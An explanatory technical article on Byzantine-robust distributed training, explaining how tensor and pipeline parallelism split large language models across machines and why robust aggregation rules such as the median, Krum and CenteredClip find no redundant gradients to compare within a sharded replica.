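# Why tensor- and pipeline-parallel training leaves no redundant gradient to compare

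## What does Byzantine-robust training compare, and how are large models split across machines?

Byzantine-robust training methods train a machine-learning model on many machines when some of them may return wrong values and nobody knows in advance which. The name comes from distributed computing, where a *Byzantine* machine is one that may send any message at all, whether because it has a defective circuit or because an attacker controls it. The same mathematical guarantees apply to both cases because they bound the harm from the worst possible message. Unlike a defective chip, however, an attacker can study the defence and choose an error that will get through it.

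Most Byzantine-robust training methods compare results from several machines that each estimate the same quantity, then discard or give less weight to the outliers. The best-known rules for doing this date from 2017 and 2018 and assume that every machine can compute a gradient for the complete model. Developers of the largest models now split a single copy across many machines, and whether results can still be compared depends on what each machine computes and sends.

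### One training step

A neural network consists of successive layers containing adjustable numbers called *parameters*, or weights. A large language model has billions of them. Training changes the weights slightly at each *training step*. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of language-model training, describes what a step involves.

In the *forward pass*, a batch of text enters the first layer as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer transforms its input and passes the result, the *activation*, to the next layer. The last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. A formula compares these probabilities with the tokens that came next in the text and returns a single number, the *loss*, which is high when the predictions are poor.

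The *backward pass* then runs through the layers in reverse, using the chain rule of calculus to find how the loss would change if each number along the way changed. Every layer produces two kinds of derivative. The derivative with respect to the layer's input, the *activation gradient*, goes back to the preceding layer, which needs it to continue the calculation. The derivative with respect to the layer's own weights is the *parameter gradient*, and it serves for the *update*:

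$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma_t\, g_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of all $d$ parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ is the parameter gradient and $\gamma_t$ is a small positive step size. The update has a minus sign because the gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Developers of language models typically accumulate gradients over one to ten million tokens before each update. These tokens are a small sample of the training data, so $g_t$ is an estimate that would differ slightly with another sample.

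### Five ways to divide the work

A single accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) does not have enough memory to train a large model. The parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model alone take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Gradients, activations and the optimizer's records often bring the total to four to ten times that, while current accelerators have tens or at most hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers therefore split training across many cooperating processes. Each process is called a *worker*, or *rank*, and usually runs on one accelerator. The part of the model that a worker holds is its *shard*, and a complete copy of the model, on however many workers, is a *replica*.

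*Data parallelism* is the oldest and simplest arrangement. In its basic form, every worker holds a full replica of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on different data. The workers then combine their parameter gradients through an *all-reduce*, which sums or averages values from several workers and gives all of them the result. Every replica applies the same update, so the replicas stay identical. In the small model that Avesani and colleagues examine, which has 128 million parameters and 12 layers, each worker contributes a gradient of about 256 megabytes once per update.

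*Pipeline parallelism* splits the model between layers and places each group of consecutive layers, called a *stage*, on a different worker. Only neighbouring stages exchange data. Each stage sends its activation to the next stage and later receives an activation gradient back. In the same small model, with 32 sequences of 1,024 tokens in a batch, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction.

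*Tensor parallelism* divides the weight matrices within each layer. The usual scheme comes from Megatron, NVIDIA's training library. *Canzona* (2026), a paper on optimizers for distributed training, describes how this scheme splits one matrix by columns and the next by rows, so that each worker can pass through both without waiting for the others. An all-reduce then adds the partial results. A standard layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 48 per batch in the 12-layer example, each over about 50 megabytes of activations or activation gradients. Because workers exchange data so often, engineers usually keep a tensor-parallel group inside one server.

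*Expert parallelism* places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different workers. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to only one or a few of them. Workers send tokens to the workers that hold their experts and receive the results through an *all-to-all* exchange, in which every worker may send different data to every other.

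*Fully sharded data parallelism* (FSDP) splits only the model's storage across workers. Each worker keeps a fraction of the parameters, gradients and optimizer state. Before a computation, the workers gather the missing parameters from one another. Each worker then computes on its own data, as in ordinary data parallelism. Afterwards, the workers sum their gradients so that each receives the total for its own fraction. FSDP requires about one and a half times as much traffic as ordinary data parallelism.

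Large runs combine several kinds of parallelism. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026), which describes a system for locating failures in training runs, lists published configurations, including Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. In that run, tensor parallelism splits each layer across 8 GPUs and pipeline parallelism splits the layers into 16 stages, so each replica of the model occupies 128 GPUs. Data parallelism runs 128 of these replicas side by side.

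### Why an average fails

The theory of Byzantine-robust training was developed for plain data parallelism. In its standard model, a trusted central machine, the *parameter server*, sends the current parameters to $n$ workers, up to $f$ of which may be Byzantine. Each honest worker, one that follows the protocol, computes a gradient on its own sample of the data and returns it. The server combines the $n$ vectors it receives, $V_1, \dots, V_n$, into one and uses it to update the parameters.

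Ordinary training combines them by averaging. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this gives a single Byzantine worker complete control. Suppose an attacker holds worker $n$ and would like the average to equal some vector $U$. It is enough to send

$$V_n = nU - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} V_i$$

and the other contributions cancel. The same trick defeats every fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights.

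Suppose five workers are training a model with only two parameters. Four honest workers send the gradients (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.9), (0.9, 2.2) and (1.1, 2.0), whose average is close to (1, 2). To reverse the update, the fifth worker, an attacker, sends (−9.2, −18.1). The average of all five is then exactly (−1, −2), which moves the parameters in a direction that increases the loss. The attacker needs to see the other gradients to hit a target this precisely, and Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers know everything the others send and can collude. A random fault would not hit a chosen target, but a large enough one would still dominate the average.

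Limiting the size of each gradient would stop the crudest version of this, but not all harm. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a few machines sending moderate values, which are hard to spot, can still reduce accuracy considerably. The all-reduce makes matters worse by mixing the contributions as it goes. Wang notes that once a wrong value has entered the sum, its source can't be identified from the result.

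### Median and Krum

*Robust aggregation* replaces the average with a rule that limits what a minority can do. Yin and colleagues analyse the *coordinate-wise median*, which treats each parameter separately:

$$g_k = \operatorname{median}\{V_1[k],\, V_2[k],\, \dots,\, V_n[k]\}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, d$$

In the example, the sorted first coordinates are −9.2, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, with median 1.0. The sorted second coordinates are −18.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.2, with median 2.0. The result, (1.0, 2.0), is a sound gradient. Even if the attacker sent a value a thousand times larger, the median would not change, because only the order of the values matters.

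No rule can entirely remove the Byzantine machines' influence. Yin and colleagues show that with $N$ data points on each of $n$ machines and a fraction $\alpha$ of the machines Byzantine, the error cannot in general fall below the order of $\alpha/\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{nN}$, even for strongly convex problems (those with a single, well-curved minimum). The median achieves this order of error if each machine holds at least roughly as many data points as there are machines.

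*Krum*, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues propose, looks at whole vectors instead of single coordinates. An obvious idea would be to take the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two colluding workers can beat it. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the whole set far from the honest gradients, and the other sends that centre, which then has the smallest total distance. Krum avoids this by counting only near neighbours. Each vector gets the score

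$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ vectors closest to $V_i$. The server uses the vector with the lowest score and ignores the rest. With five workers and $f = 1$, each score adds up the squared distances to the two nearest neighbours:

| Worker | Gradient | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 2.0) | 0.01, 0.05 | 0.06 |
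| 2 | (1.2, 1.9) | 0.02, 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 3 | (0.9, 2.2) | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 4 | (1.1, 2.0) | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 (Byzantine) | (−9.2, −18.1) | 508.05, 508.16 | 1,016.21 |

Worker 4 wins, and the update uses (1.1, 2.0).

The guarantee requires $n \ge 2f + 3$, so tolerating one Byzantine worker takes at least five workers. Each vector's score counts $n - f - 2$ neighbours. Up to $f$ of them may be Byzantine, so at least $n - 2f - 2$ are honest, and the condition ensures that this number is at least one. The rule can therefore select a Byzantine vector only if that vector lies near some honest gradients. With five workers and $f = 2$, the condition fails. Each score would count only one neighbour, so two attackers who sent the same absurd vector would both score zero.

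The second condition, on noise, is more troublesome for large models. The typical distance between an honest gradient and the true one must be smaller than the length of the true gradient divided by a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, the factor is $\sqrt{18}$, about 4.2. The toy example easily meets this condition, with a spread of about 0.2 around a gradient of length 2.3, but a real run may not. Larger batches reduce the noise, but the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so the condition is likely to be hardest to meet late in the run.

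In high dimensions, distance can miss a large change to a single parameter. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a later finding that an attacker can leave a Krum-trained network useless by making such a change, with little effect on the overall distance. Honest gradients differ slightly in every coordinate, and over billions of coordinates those differences add up to enough distance to hide one big change.

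### The assumption underneath

Under both rules, the server measures how closely the workers' vectors agree, without repeating any worker's calculation to check that it is right. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest workers' vectors are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient, $\mathbb{E}[V_i] = \nabla Q(x_t)$, where $Q$ is the loss over all the data. Agreement is evidence of correctness under this assumption because every honest worker estimates the same vector, so honest answers cluster and a distant answer is suspect.

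Other defences depend more heavily on the same fact. Konstantinidis and colleagues describe schemes that give several workers the same batch, so that honest workers should return matching gradients and a majority vote can identify the correct one. One of these schemes, DRACO, recovers the exact gradient despite $q$ Byzantine workers if at least $2q + 1$ workers perform each task.

How much of this is a feature of particular rules, and how much is unavoidable? Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, answer for a general setting in which each of $n$ agents has its own cost function $Q_i(x)$ and up to $f$ agents are Byzantine, with $n > 2f$. Let $H$ be the set of honest agents. An algorithm has *exact* tolerance if it always finds a point that minimises the honest agents' total cost, $\sum_{i \in H} Q_i(x)$, whatever the others send. Write $M(S)$ for the set of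 points at which the total cost of a group of agents $S$ is lowest. For convex, differentiable costs whose sums have a finite minimum, the theorem states that exact tolerance is possible if and only if the costs have *2f-redundancy*:

$$M(S) = M(H) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq H \text{ with } |S| \ge n - 2f$$

In words, any $n - 2f$ honest agents must already determine the answer that all the honest agents together would give.

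For example, suppose three agents, one of them Byzantine ($f = 1$), report the costs $x^2$, $(x-1)^2$ and $(x-5)^2$. The right answer is 0.5 if the third agent is Byzantine, 2.5 if the second is, and 3 if the first is. The server receives the same three reports in each case, so it cannot tell which answer is right. If the honest costs were instead $(x-1)^2$ and $3(x-1)^2$, both would be minimized at 1, and a false third report could not change the answer.

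Gupta and Vaidya prove necessity by comparing two runs that the server cannot tell apart. In the first, all agents are honest; in the second, agent $i$ is Byzantine but reports the same cost $Q_i$. The server receives identical reports, so its output $\hat{x}$ is the same in both runs and must minimise the total cost both with and without $Q_i$. The gradient of both totals is zero at $\hat{x}$, and subtracting one from the other gives $\nabla Q_i(\hat{x}) = 0$. Since $Q_i$ is convex, $\hat{x}$ minimises $Q_i$ alone. The same reasoning holds for every agent, so all the costs share a minimum. Because this limit comes from what the reports contain, a better aggregation rule cannot remove it.

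Data parallelism easily meets the condition when all workers draw their data from one distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Each worker then has the same expected cost, $Q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}[\ell(x, z)]$, where $\ell(x, z)$ is the loss on a data point $z$. The total over any set $S$ of workers is $|S| \cdot Q(x)$, which has its minimum at the same $x$ as $Q(x)$ because $|S|$ is positive. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Decentralized Optimization under Minimal Redundancy* (Gupta, Doan and Vaidya, 2020) therefore counts learning on homogeneous data among the cases where redundancy is easy to obtain.

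With finite samples, the workers' cost functions differ slightly, so the redundancy is only approximate. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) describes a relaxed version of the theorem in which an algorithm can get correspondingly close to the right answer if the minima of the relevant groups lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other. This version does not need convex cost functions, which matters because the losses of deep networks are generally not convex. According to the survey, however, the convergence proofs for most practical aggregation rules still need standard assumptions, often including convexity.

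All of these results assume $n$ workers that each return an estimate of the same $d$-dimensional gradient. Krum needs at least five such estimates to tolerate one Byzantine worker. The 128 workers in a single replica of Llama 3 405B together produce only one, with each worker supplying a different piece of it.

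## What does a machine holding part of the model compute that no other machine does?

In the Llama 3 405B run, each of the 128 workers in a replica holds roughly 3 billion of the model's parameters. Apart from a small remainder, no other worker in that replica holds the same ones. Everything a worker sends depends on its parameters, so the other workers lack the quantities needed to recompute it. This holds for both tensor and pipeline parallelism, although the missing quantities differ.

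### Splitting one layer between workers

Current language models are built from transformer layers. Each has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms every token separately. The feed-forward block is the easier one to follow. It multiplies its input $X$, which has one row per token, by a matrix $A$, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix $B$:

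$$Y = \operatorname{act}(XA), \qquad Z = YB$$

Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, explain why the first matrix should be split by columns. If the workers split $A$ by rows, each would have only a share of every entry of $XA$. They would have to add up the shares before going on, because $\operatorname{act}(X_1A_1 + X_2A_2)$ is not the same as $\operatorname{act}(X_1A_1) + \operatorname{act}(X_2A_2)$. A split by columns gives each worker some complete entries, to which it can apply the nonlinear function at once. Splitting $B$ by rows then lets it carry on to the second multiplication without waiting. With $k$ workers, worker $i$ holds the columns $A_i$ and the matching rows $B_i$, and computes

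$$Y_i = \operatorname{act}(XA_i), \qquad Z_i = Y_iB_i$$

An all-reduce then gives every worker the sum, $Z = \sum_i Z_i$.

All the workers hold $X$, but only worker $i$ holds $A_i$ and $B_i$, so no other worker in the replica can compute $Y_i$ or $Z_i$. $Y_i$ never leaves the worker, and $Z_i$ leaves it only as one term of a sum.

The backward pass has the same structure. Let $G = \partial L/\partial Z$ be the activation gradient that comes back from the following layer, which every worker also holds. The chain rule gives

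$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B_i} = Y_i^\top G, \qquad D_i = (G B_i^\top) \odot \operatorname{act}'(XA_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i} = X^\top D_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial X} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} D_i A_i^\top$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\operatorname{act}'$ is the derivative of the nonlinear function. The gradient of $B_i$ requires $Y_i$, and the gradient of $A_i$ requires both $A_i$ and $B_i$, so again only worker $i$ can compute either. The activation gradient for $X$ is a sum to which each worker can contribute exactly one term, and a second all-reduce adds the terms together.

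In the scheme of Shoeybi and colleagues, each worker then updates its own shard and does not exchange the updated values with the others. No other worker in the same replica therefore receives the parameter gradients of $A_i$ and $B_i$. They go only to the workers that hold the same shard in other replicas.

Attention blocks divide in the same way. An attention block contains several *heads*, which run independently, each with its own weight matrices. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) writes the block's output as a sum with one term per head. Any worker holding all of a head's matrices could compute that head's term, but the block is split so that only one worker holds them.

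Some of Megatron's optimizations further reduce how much of each other's results the workers receive. The model's last matrix produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary (50,257 entries for GPT-2). Gathering all the scores on every worker would be slow, so Shoeybi and colleagues merge the multiplication with the loss calculation. The workers then exchange single numbers for each token instead of their scores.

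### What happens when one partial sum is false

This example uses two workers and a block small enough to calculate by hand. The input is $x = (1, 2)$, $A$ is the identity matrix and $B$ is the column $(3, 4)$. The nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The target output is 10, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(z - 10)^2$.

Worker 1 holds the first column of $A$, which is $(1, 0)$, and the weight $B_1 = 3$. It computes $Y_1 = 1$ and sends the partial sum 3. Worker 2 holds the second column, $(0, 1)$, and the weight $B_2 = 4$. It computes $Y_2 = 2$ and should send 8. The total is then 11, which is slightly too high, so training should lower it.

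Suppose that worker 2 is Byzantine and sends −8 instead, but otherwise follows the protocol:

| Quantity | Worker 2 sends 8 | Worker 2 sends −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total on both workers, $z$ | 11 | −5 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 112.5 |
| Gradient of the output, $G = z - 10$ | 1 | −15 |
| Worker 1's gradient for $B_1$ | 1 | −15 |
| Worker 1's gradient for $A_1$ | (3, 6) | (−45, −90) |
| Activation gradient for $x$ | (3, 4) | (−45, −60) |

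Worker 1 has made no mistake. It multiplied its own $Y_1 = 1$ by the gradient for an output of −5, and nothing it holds shows that this output is wrong. With a step size of 0.01, it raises $B_1$ from 3 to 3.15, where honest training would have lowered it to 2.99. $A_1$ also moves in the wrong direction, so after one update worker 1's partial sum for the same input rises from 3 to about 10.2 instead of falling to about 2.5. The gradient in the last row of the table goes back to the preceding layer, so every earlier layer also receives a gradient −15 times the right one.

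Comparing the two workers' totals would not reveal a false input to the sum. Both hold −5 because the all-reduce worked correctly and gave every worker the same result, as NVIDIA's documentation for its communication library specifies in *Collective Operations*. The comparison could catch a worker that altered the total while passing it on, since the copies would then differ, but an attacker can avoid this by falsifying the input instead.

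The workers also cannot replace the sum with a robust rule. Blanchard and colleagues showed that one Byzantine worker can steer any fixed weighted sum, and an all-reduce is such a sum. Worker 2 can make the total equal $U$ by sending $U - Z_1$. The median and Krum work in data parallelism because honest gradients lie close together. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the outputs of different weights, so they need not be similar, even though they have the same shape and a program could take their median. The median of 3 and 8 is 5.5, but the correct sum is 11. Discarding an outlier would also fail, because it would remove part of the layer.

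Worker 1 holds the input, $x$, and can also subtract its own 3 from the total to find that worker 2 contributed −8. (With eight workers, it would find only the combined contribution of the other seven.) But an honest worker would send −8 if $B_2$ were −4. An attacker who ran the correct program with −4 in place of 4 would match that honest worker on every input, so collecting more inputs and outputs would not expose the fraud. The argument resembles Gupta and Vaidya's proof, in which an algorithm has to treat two runs alike because it receives the same reports in both. To reject the −8, worker 1 would need to know that $B_2$ should be 4, which would require keeping a copy of worker 2's shard and following every update to it, the duplication that splitting the model was meant to avoid.

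### What the neighbours of a pipeline stage can see

Pipeline parallelism has no sum to hide in. Each stage sends its results directly to the next, and the receiver knows who sent them. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, write such a model as a chain of functions, one per stage:

$$F(x) = f_p \circ f_{p-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1(x), \qquad h_s = f_s(h_{s-1};\, \theta_s), \qquad h_0 = x$$

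Here $\theta_s$ contains the weights of stage $s$ and $h_s$ is the activation it sends forward. Writing $g_s = \partial L/\partial h_s$ for the activation gradient that comes back to it, the stage has two derivatives to compute:

$$g_{s-1} = \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_s, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_s} = \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial \theta_s}\right)^{\!\top} g_s$$

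It sends the first to stage $s-1$ and uses the second to update its own weights. Both depend on $\theta_s$.

The preceding stage sends $h_{s-1}$ and receives $g_{s-1}$, so it has the forward input and backward output of stage $s$. The following stage receives $h_s$ and sends $g_s$, so it has the forward output and backward input. If the two pooled their records, they would have every input and output of stage $s$. They would still lack $\theta_s$, which leaves the same problem as with $B_2$ above, because a stage that ran the right program with the wrong weights would produce a consistent record. Neither neighbour receives the parameter gradient.

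The same small model can be cut into three stages. The first supplies $x = (1, 2)$, the middle one computes $y = \operatorname{ReLU}(xA)$, which should be $(1, 2)$, and the last computes $z = yB$ and the loss. Suppose the middle stage does no work and sends $(0, 0)$, which is a possible output because ReLU returns zero for negative inputs. The last stage then computes $z = 0$ and a loss of 50. Its parameter gradient is $y$ multiplied by the error of −10, which is $(0, 0)$, so its weights do not change, however large the error. In the backward pass after a correct forward pass, the middle stage should return $(3, 4)$ to the first stage. If it instead returns $(-3, -4)$, it reverses the update of everything before it.

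### Two structural arguments about pipelines

The all-zero vector is an example from *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024), a paper on decentralized training, in which many independent contributors lend machines to one run. *Position* assumes that any stage may be malicious except the first and last, which belong to the owner of the training data and its labels. It also assumes that the attacker knows the framework and most details of the training. Under these assumptions, the paper gives two reasons why defences developed for data parallelism do not carry over to this setting.

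It calls the first a "lack of comparable values". The defences it refers to come from federated learning, a form of data-parallel training in which each participant has a complete copy of the model, so voting or outlier detection can compare the participants' gradients. An outlier test needs more than one value, but a pipeline stage receives only one activation from one predecessor.

This argument rests partly on the assumption, stated by Lu and colleagues, that most people who start a decentralized run can afford only one pipeline. They acknowledge that more pipelines would supply values to compare, but consider it hard to get enough of them without tying up too much computing power. A large company can run many pipelines, and Llama 3 405B trained on 128 in parallel. The argument holds in full within each of those pipelines, but for the whole run it depends on whether stages at the same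 position in different pipelines can usefully check one another.

The second argument is that each pipeline stage depends on the one before it. A data-parallel worker sends its gradient to a server, which can reject a bad one before it affects anyone else. In a pipeline, the next stage has to compute with whatever it receives, so even a stage that computes correctly passes the error on. Adding pipelines does not change this unless somebody compares their values before the next stage uses them.

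Dolatabadi and colleagues note that a network's nonlinear layers can amplify a small error, so a corruption from an early stage may cross a detection threshold only several stages later. The alarm then points to an honest worker. The three-stage example is a mild case, since the loss of 50 first appears at the last stage, whose arithmetic is correct.

Lu and colleagues add that activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, which would make any rule based on an average less accurate. They do not measure this, but it is plausible because a parameter gradient adds up contributions from thousands of tokens or more, which smooths out their differences, while each row of an activation belongs to a single token. They also note that data-parallel workers exchange values with the server once per iteration, whereas the number of exchanges in a pipeline grows with its length. A pipeline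 of 16 stages has 15 boundaries, and every small batch crosses each of them twice, so a check at every crossing would have to add very little overhead.

### The duplicates that survive

Splitting a layer among workers still leaves some computation and data duplicated. Between the large matrix multiplications, the model runs operations that take less compute. *Layer normalization* rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread and then applies a few learned weights. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training, and a *residual connection* adds a block's input to its output. Shoeybi and colleagues could have had one GPU do this work and broadcast the results, but found it better to repeat it on every GPU in the tensor-parallel group. Each GPU therefore keeps its own copy of the layer-normalization weights. Arfeen and colleagues note that every worker in the group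 also holds the full output activations of an attention or feed-forward block, and hence of a pipeline stage.

These copies take up a lot of memory, which gives engineers a reason to get rid of them. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, work out how many bytes of activations each worker must store per layer when $t$ workers share it:

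$$sbh\left(10 + \frac{24}{t} + \frac{5as}{ht}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the number of tokens in a sequence, $b$ the number of sequences processed together, $h$ the length of each token's vector and $a$ the number of attention heads. The 10 represents the duplicated activations, which adding workers does not reduce. With $t = 8$, the second term falls to 3. Ignoring the last term, which covers the attention scores, 10/13 of the activations a worker stores are then also stored on seven other workers.

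The duplicated operations treat each token independently, so the workers can share them out by token. Korthikanti and colleagues call this *sequence parallelism*. Each all-reduce becomes two steps. In a *reduce-scatter*, every worker receives the sum for its own slice of the tokens only, and it carries out the normalization and dropout for that slice. In an *all-gather*, the workers send each other their slices, so that all of them have the complete input for the next multiplication. A standard all-reduce already consists of these two steps, so the change requires no extra bandwidth. Because the workers now share out the duplicated activations too, the 10 in the expression above becomes $10/t$, and each worker stores

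$$\frac{sbh}{t}\left(34 + \frac{5as}{h}\right)$$

Sequence parallelism also removes most of the remaining redundancy. Before the change, eight workers each normalized all the tokens, and their results had to match. Afterwards, each token is normalized by only one worker, and the others receive copies of that result through the all-gather.

The layer-normalization weights stay duplicated, but each worker now computes their gradients from different tokens. NVIDIA's *core.distributed.finalize_model_grads*, a page of the Megatron documentation, lists the all-reduce that adds these gradients together. Before that sum, the workers hold separate estimates of the gradient for the same few weights, much as data-parallel workers do. These estimates are not quite comparable, because one worker always has the beginning of each sequence and another the end. The same page lists an all-reduce between the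 first and last pipeline stages for the gradients of the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Workers in those two stages can also hold the same weights while computing different contributions to their gradient.

### What a mismatch would reveal

Comparing the surviving copies can be worthwhile. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the 2022 training of BLOOM-176B, a language model that ran on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. For layers that the workers did not split, the optimizer applied gradient clipping, which limits the size of an update, on the first GPU only. The copies of the layer-normalization weights therefore received different updates and drifted apart. The program raised no error and the loss looked normal. The developers noticed the bug after ten days, while looking into another problem, and needed nine more days to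 merge the copies and contain the damage.

When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small model with four tensor-parallel workers, merging the divergent copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 iterations and by 4.7% after 4,000. A simple rule that weights not split across workers must be identical on all of them would have caught the bug early. The paper's tool, TrainCheck, infers such rules from training programs that are known to work. It detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors, with various causes, within one iteration.

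The BLOOM fault occurred in the local update, after the workers had combined their results. A fault that enters before or during an all-reduce spreads to all the copies equally. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in the software for training DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With eight tensor-parallel workers, certain normalization weights received eight times their proper gradient, because the program ran an all-reduce on a gradient that had already been all-reduced. After the first all-reduce, each worker held the correct total. The second added the eight identical totals and gave every worker the same wrong number, so comparing the workers would have shown no difference.

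Wen and colleagues found the error by comparing the gradients with an outside reference. To produce the reference, they ran one training step on the same data with the model's published code, on an ordinary processor and without splitting anything. They argue for using an outside reference because two runs of one framework can share the same faulty code. Their check is designed to find software errors before a long run begins, so it doesn't protect against a machine that starts to go wrong weeks later.

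The surviving duplicates offer almost no protection against a deliberate attacker. Layer normalization accounts for less than 1% of a model's weights, according to Jiang and colleagues. The attacker holds a correct copy of those weights and can report it truthfully while sending false partial sums from the rest. In the two-worker example, if a normalization step followed the corrupted sum, both workers would compute it from −5 and their results would match exactly.

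Checking the split computation itself requires repeating it with the same weights and input. Ma, Pei and colleagues did this to study accidental faults in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). They paired each of 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests, by giving wrong results without reporting an error, with a healthy server. They then trained the same model on both, with the same tensor-parallel shards in the same positions. A deterministic compiler ensured that two healthy servers would give exactly the same results, so any difference came from a fault.

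Ma and colleagues compared the output of each attention and feed-forward block before the workers combined their partial results, because afterwards the wrong values would have spread to workers that had computed correctly. They then overwrote the faulty server's values with the healthy ones, to keep one block's errors out of the next. Twelve of the 15 servers produced mismatches in this test. On the worst server, an average of 2.9% of the values from the forward pass of attention were wrong. On another, mismatches appeared only in the backward pass of the feed-forward block, at an average rate below one in a hundred trillion. To find these mismatches, the experimenters had to pair each server under test with one they already knew was healthy.

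## Do data-parallel copies supply the missing comparison?

Meta trained Llama 3 405B as 128 data-parallel replicas, so each shard of the model sat on 128 GPUs. Workers within a replica can't check each other's results, but each worker has 127 counterparts in the other replicas that hold the same weights and compute gradients for the same parameters. It seems that a robust aggregation rule could compare those gradients.

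*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) presents a Byzantine-tolerant protocol for volunteers who pool their computers to train a model. The protocol is restricted to data parallelism, but the paper notes that most model-parallel systems still use data parallelism between workers at the same stage. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) surveys methods of this kind, including that protocol, and adds in passing that they "do not generalize to sharded training". The two remarks seem to conflict, but each is right about a different part of the 2022 protocol.

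### How many peers a shard has

The workers that hold the same shard in different replicas form a *peer group*. Wang identifies peers by their position in the layout. They must have the same tensor-parallel slice, pipeline stage and experts, and differ only in replica. With four replicas of two tensor-parallel workers each, numbered consecutively from 0 to 7, the even-numbered workers form one peer group and the odd-numbered workers form the other. A disagreement between two peers doesn't show which one is wrong, so identifying a faulty worker takes at least three peers.

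The table below gives layouts that Wang collected from published runs, plus a second Llama 3 configuration, for very long texts, from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). TP, PP, DP, EP and CP stand for tensor, pipeline, data, expert and context parallelism, and the number after each is how many ways it divides the work. The last column applies Krum's condition, $n \ge 2f + 3$, to the peer group.

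| Run | GPUs | Layout | Peers per shard | Byzantine peers Krum allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaScale 175B | 12,288 | TP8, PP8, DP192 | 192 | 94 |
| Llama 3 405B, 8,192-token sequences | 16,384 | TP8, PP16, DP128 | 128 | 62 |
| GLM-130B | 768 | TP4, PP8, DP24 | 24 | 10 |
| MegaScale-MoE | 1,440 | PP15, EP8, DP12 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 3 405B, 131,072-token sequences | 16,384 | TP8, CP16, PP16, DP8 | 8 | 2 |
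| Megatron 1T | 3,072 | TP8, PP64, DP6 | 6 | 1 |

A bigger cluster does not necessarily have more peers. Megatron 1T ran on four times as many GPUs as GLM-130B but had a quarter as many peers, because each of its replicas occupied 512 GPUs.

The long-sequence configuration of Llama 3 uses *context parallelism*, which divides a single long text among several workers. *WLB-LLM* (2025) describes these workers as holding copies of the same parameters and processing different parts of the sequence. If we count them, 128 GPUs still hold a copy of each shard. But in Llama 3, the 16 workers that share a sequence also gather one another's intermediate results in every attention block, so an error on one reaches the other 15, and the 128 GPUs form only eight independent groups.

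Mixture-of-experts models can have even fewer independent copies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a layout of 2,048 GPUs with 16 pipeline stages, 64-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism. Each stage therefore has 128 GPUs, and a full set of its experts occupies 64, so there are two copies of each expert. All 128 GPUs hold the stage's attention weights, but these copies are not independent, because each group of 64 GPUs sends its tokens through shared experts, and a corrupt expert can return false results to any GPU in its group. Comparing the two groups could at best show that something was wrong in one of them.

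### Applying a robust rule to one shard at a time

In principle, a peer group can use a robust rule. The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately, so applying it to each shard gives the same result as applying it to whole gradients. Krum, which selects the vector closest to its neighbours, might choose replica 17's gradient for one shard and replica 90's for the next. The resulting update would combine gradients from different batches, but each piece would still be an estimate of the right gradient for its shard.

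Gorbunov and colleagues already divide the gradient in this way to save bandwidth. Each of $n$ peers cuts its gradient into $n$ parts and sends one to every other peer, so that peer $j$ receives everybody's version of part $j$. It combines them with a rule called CenteredClip, whose result $x$ solves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - x)\,\min\left\{1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - x\rVert}\right\} = 0$$

where $g_i$ is peer $i$'s version of the part. Without the second factor, the solution would be the ordinary average. The factor shortens every difference longer than $\tau$ to exactly $\tau$, so a peer gains nothing by sending a more extreme value in the same direction.

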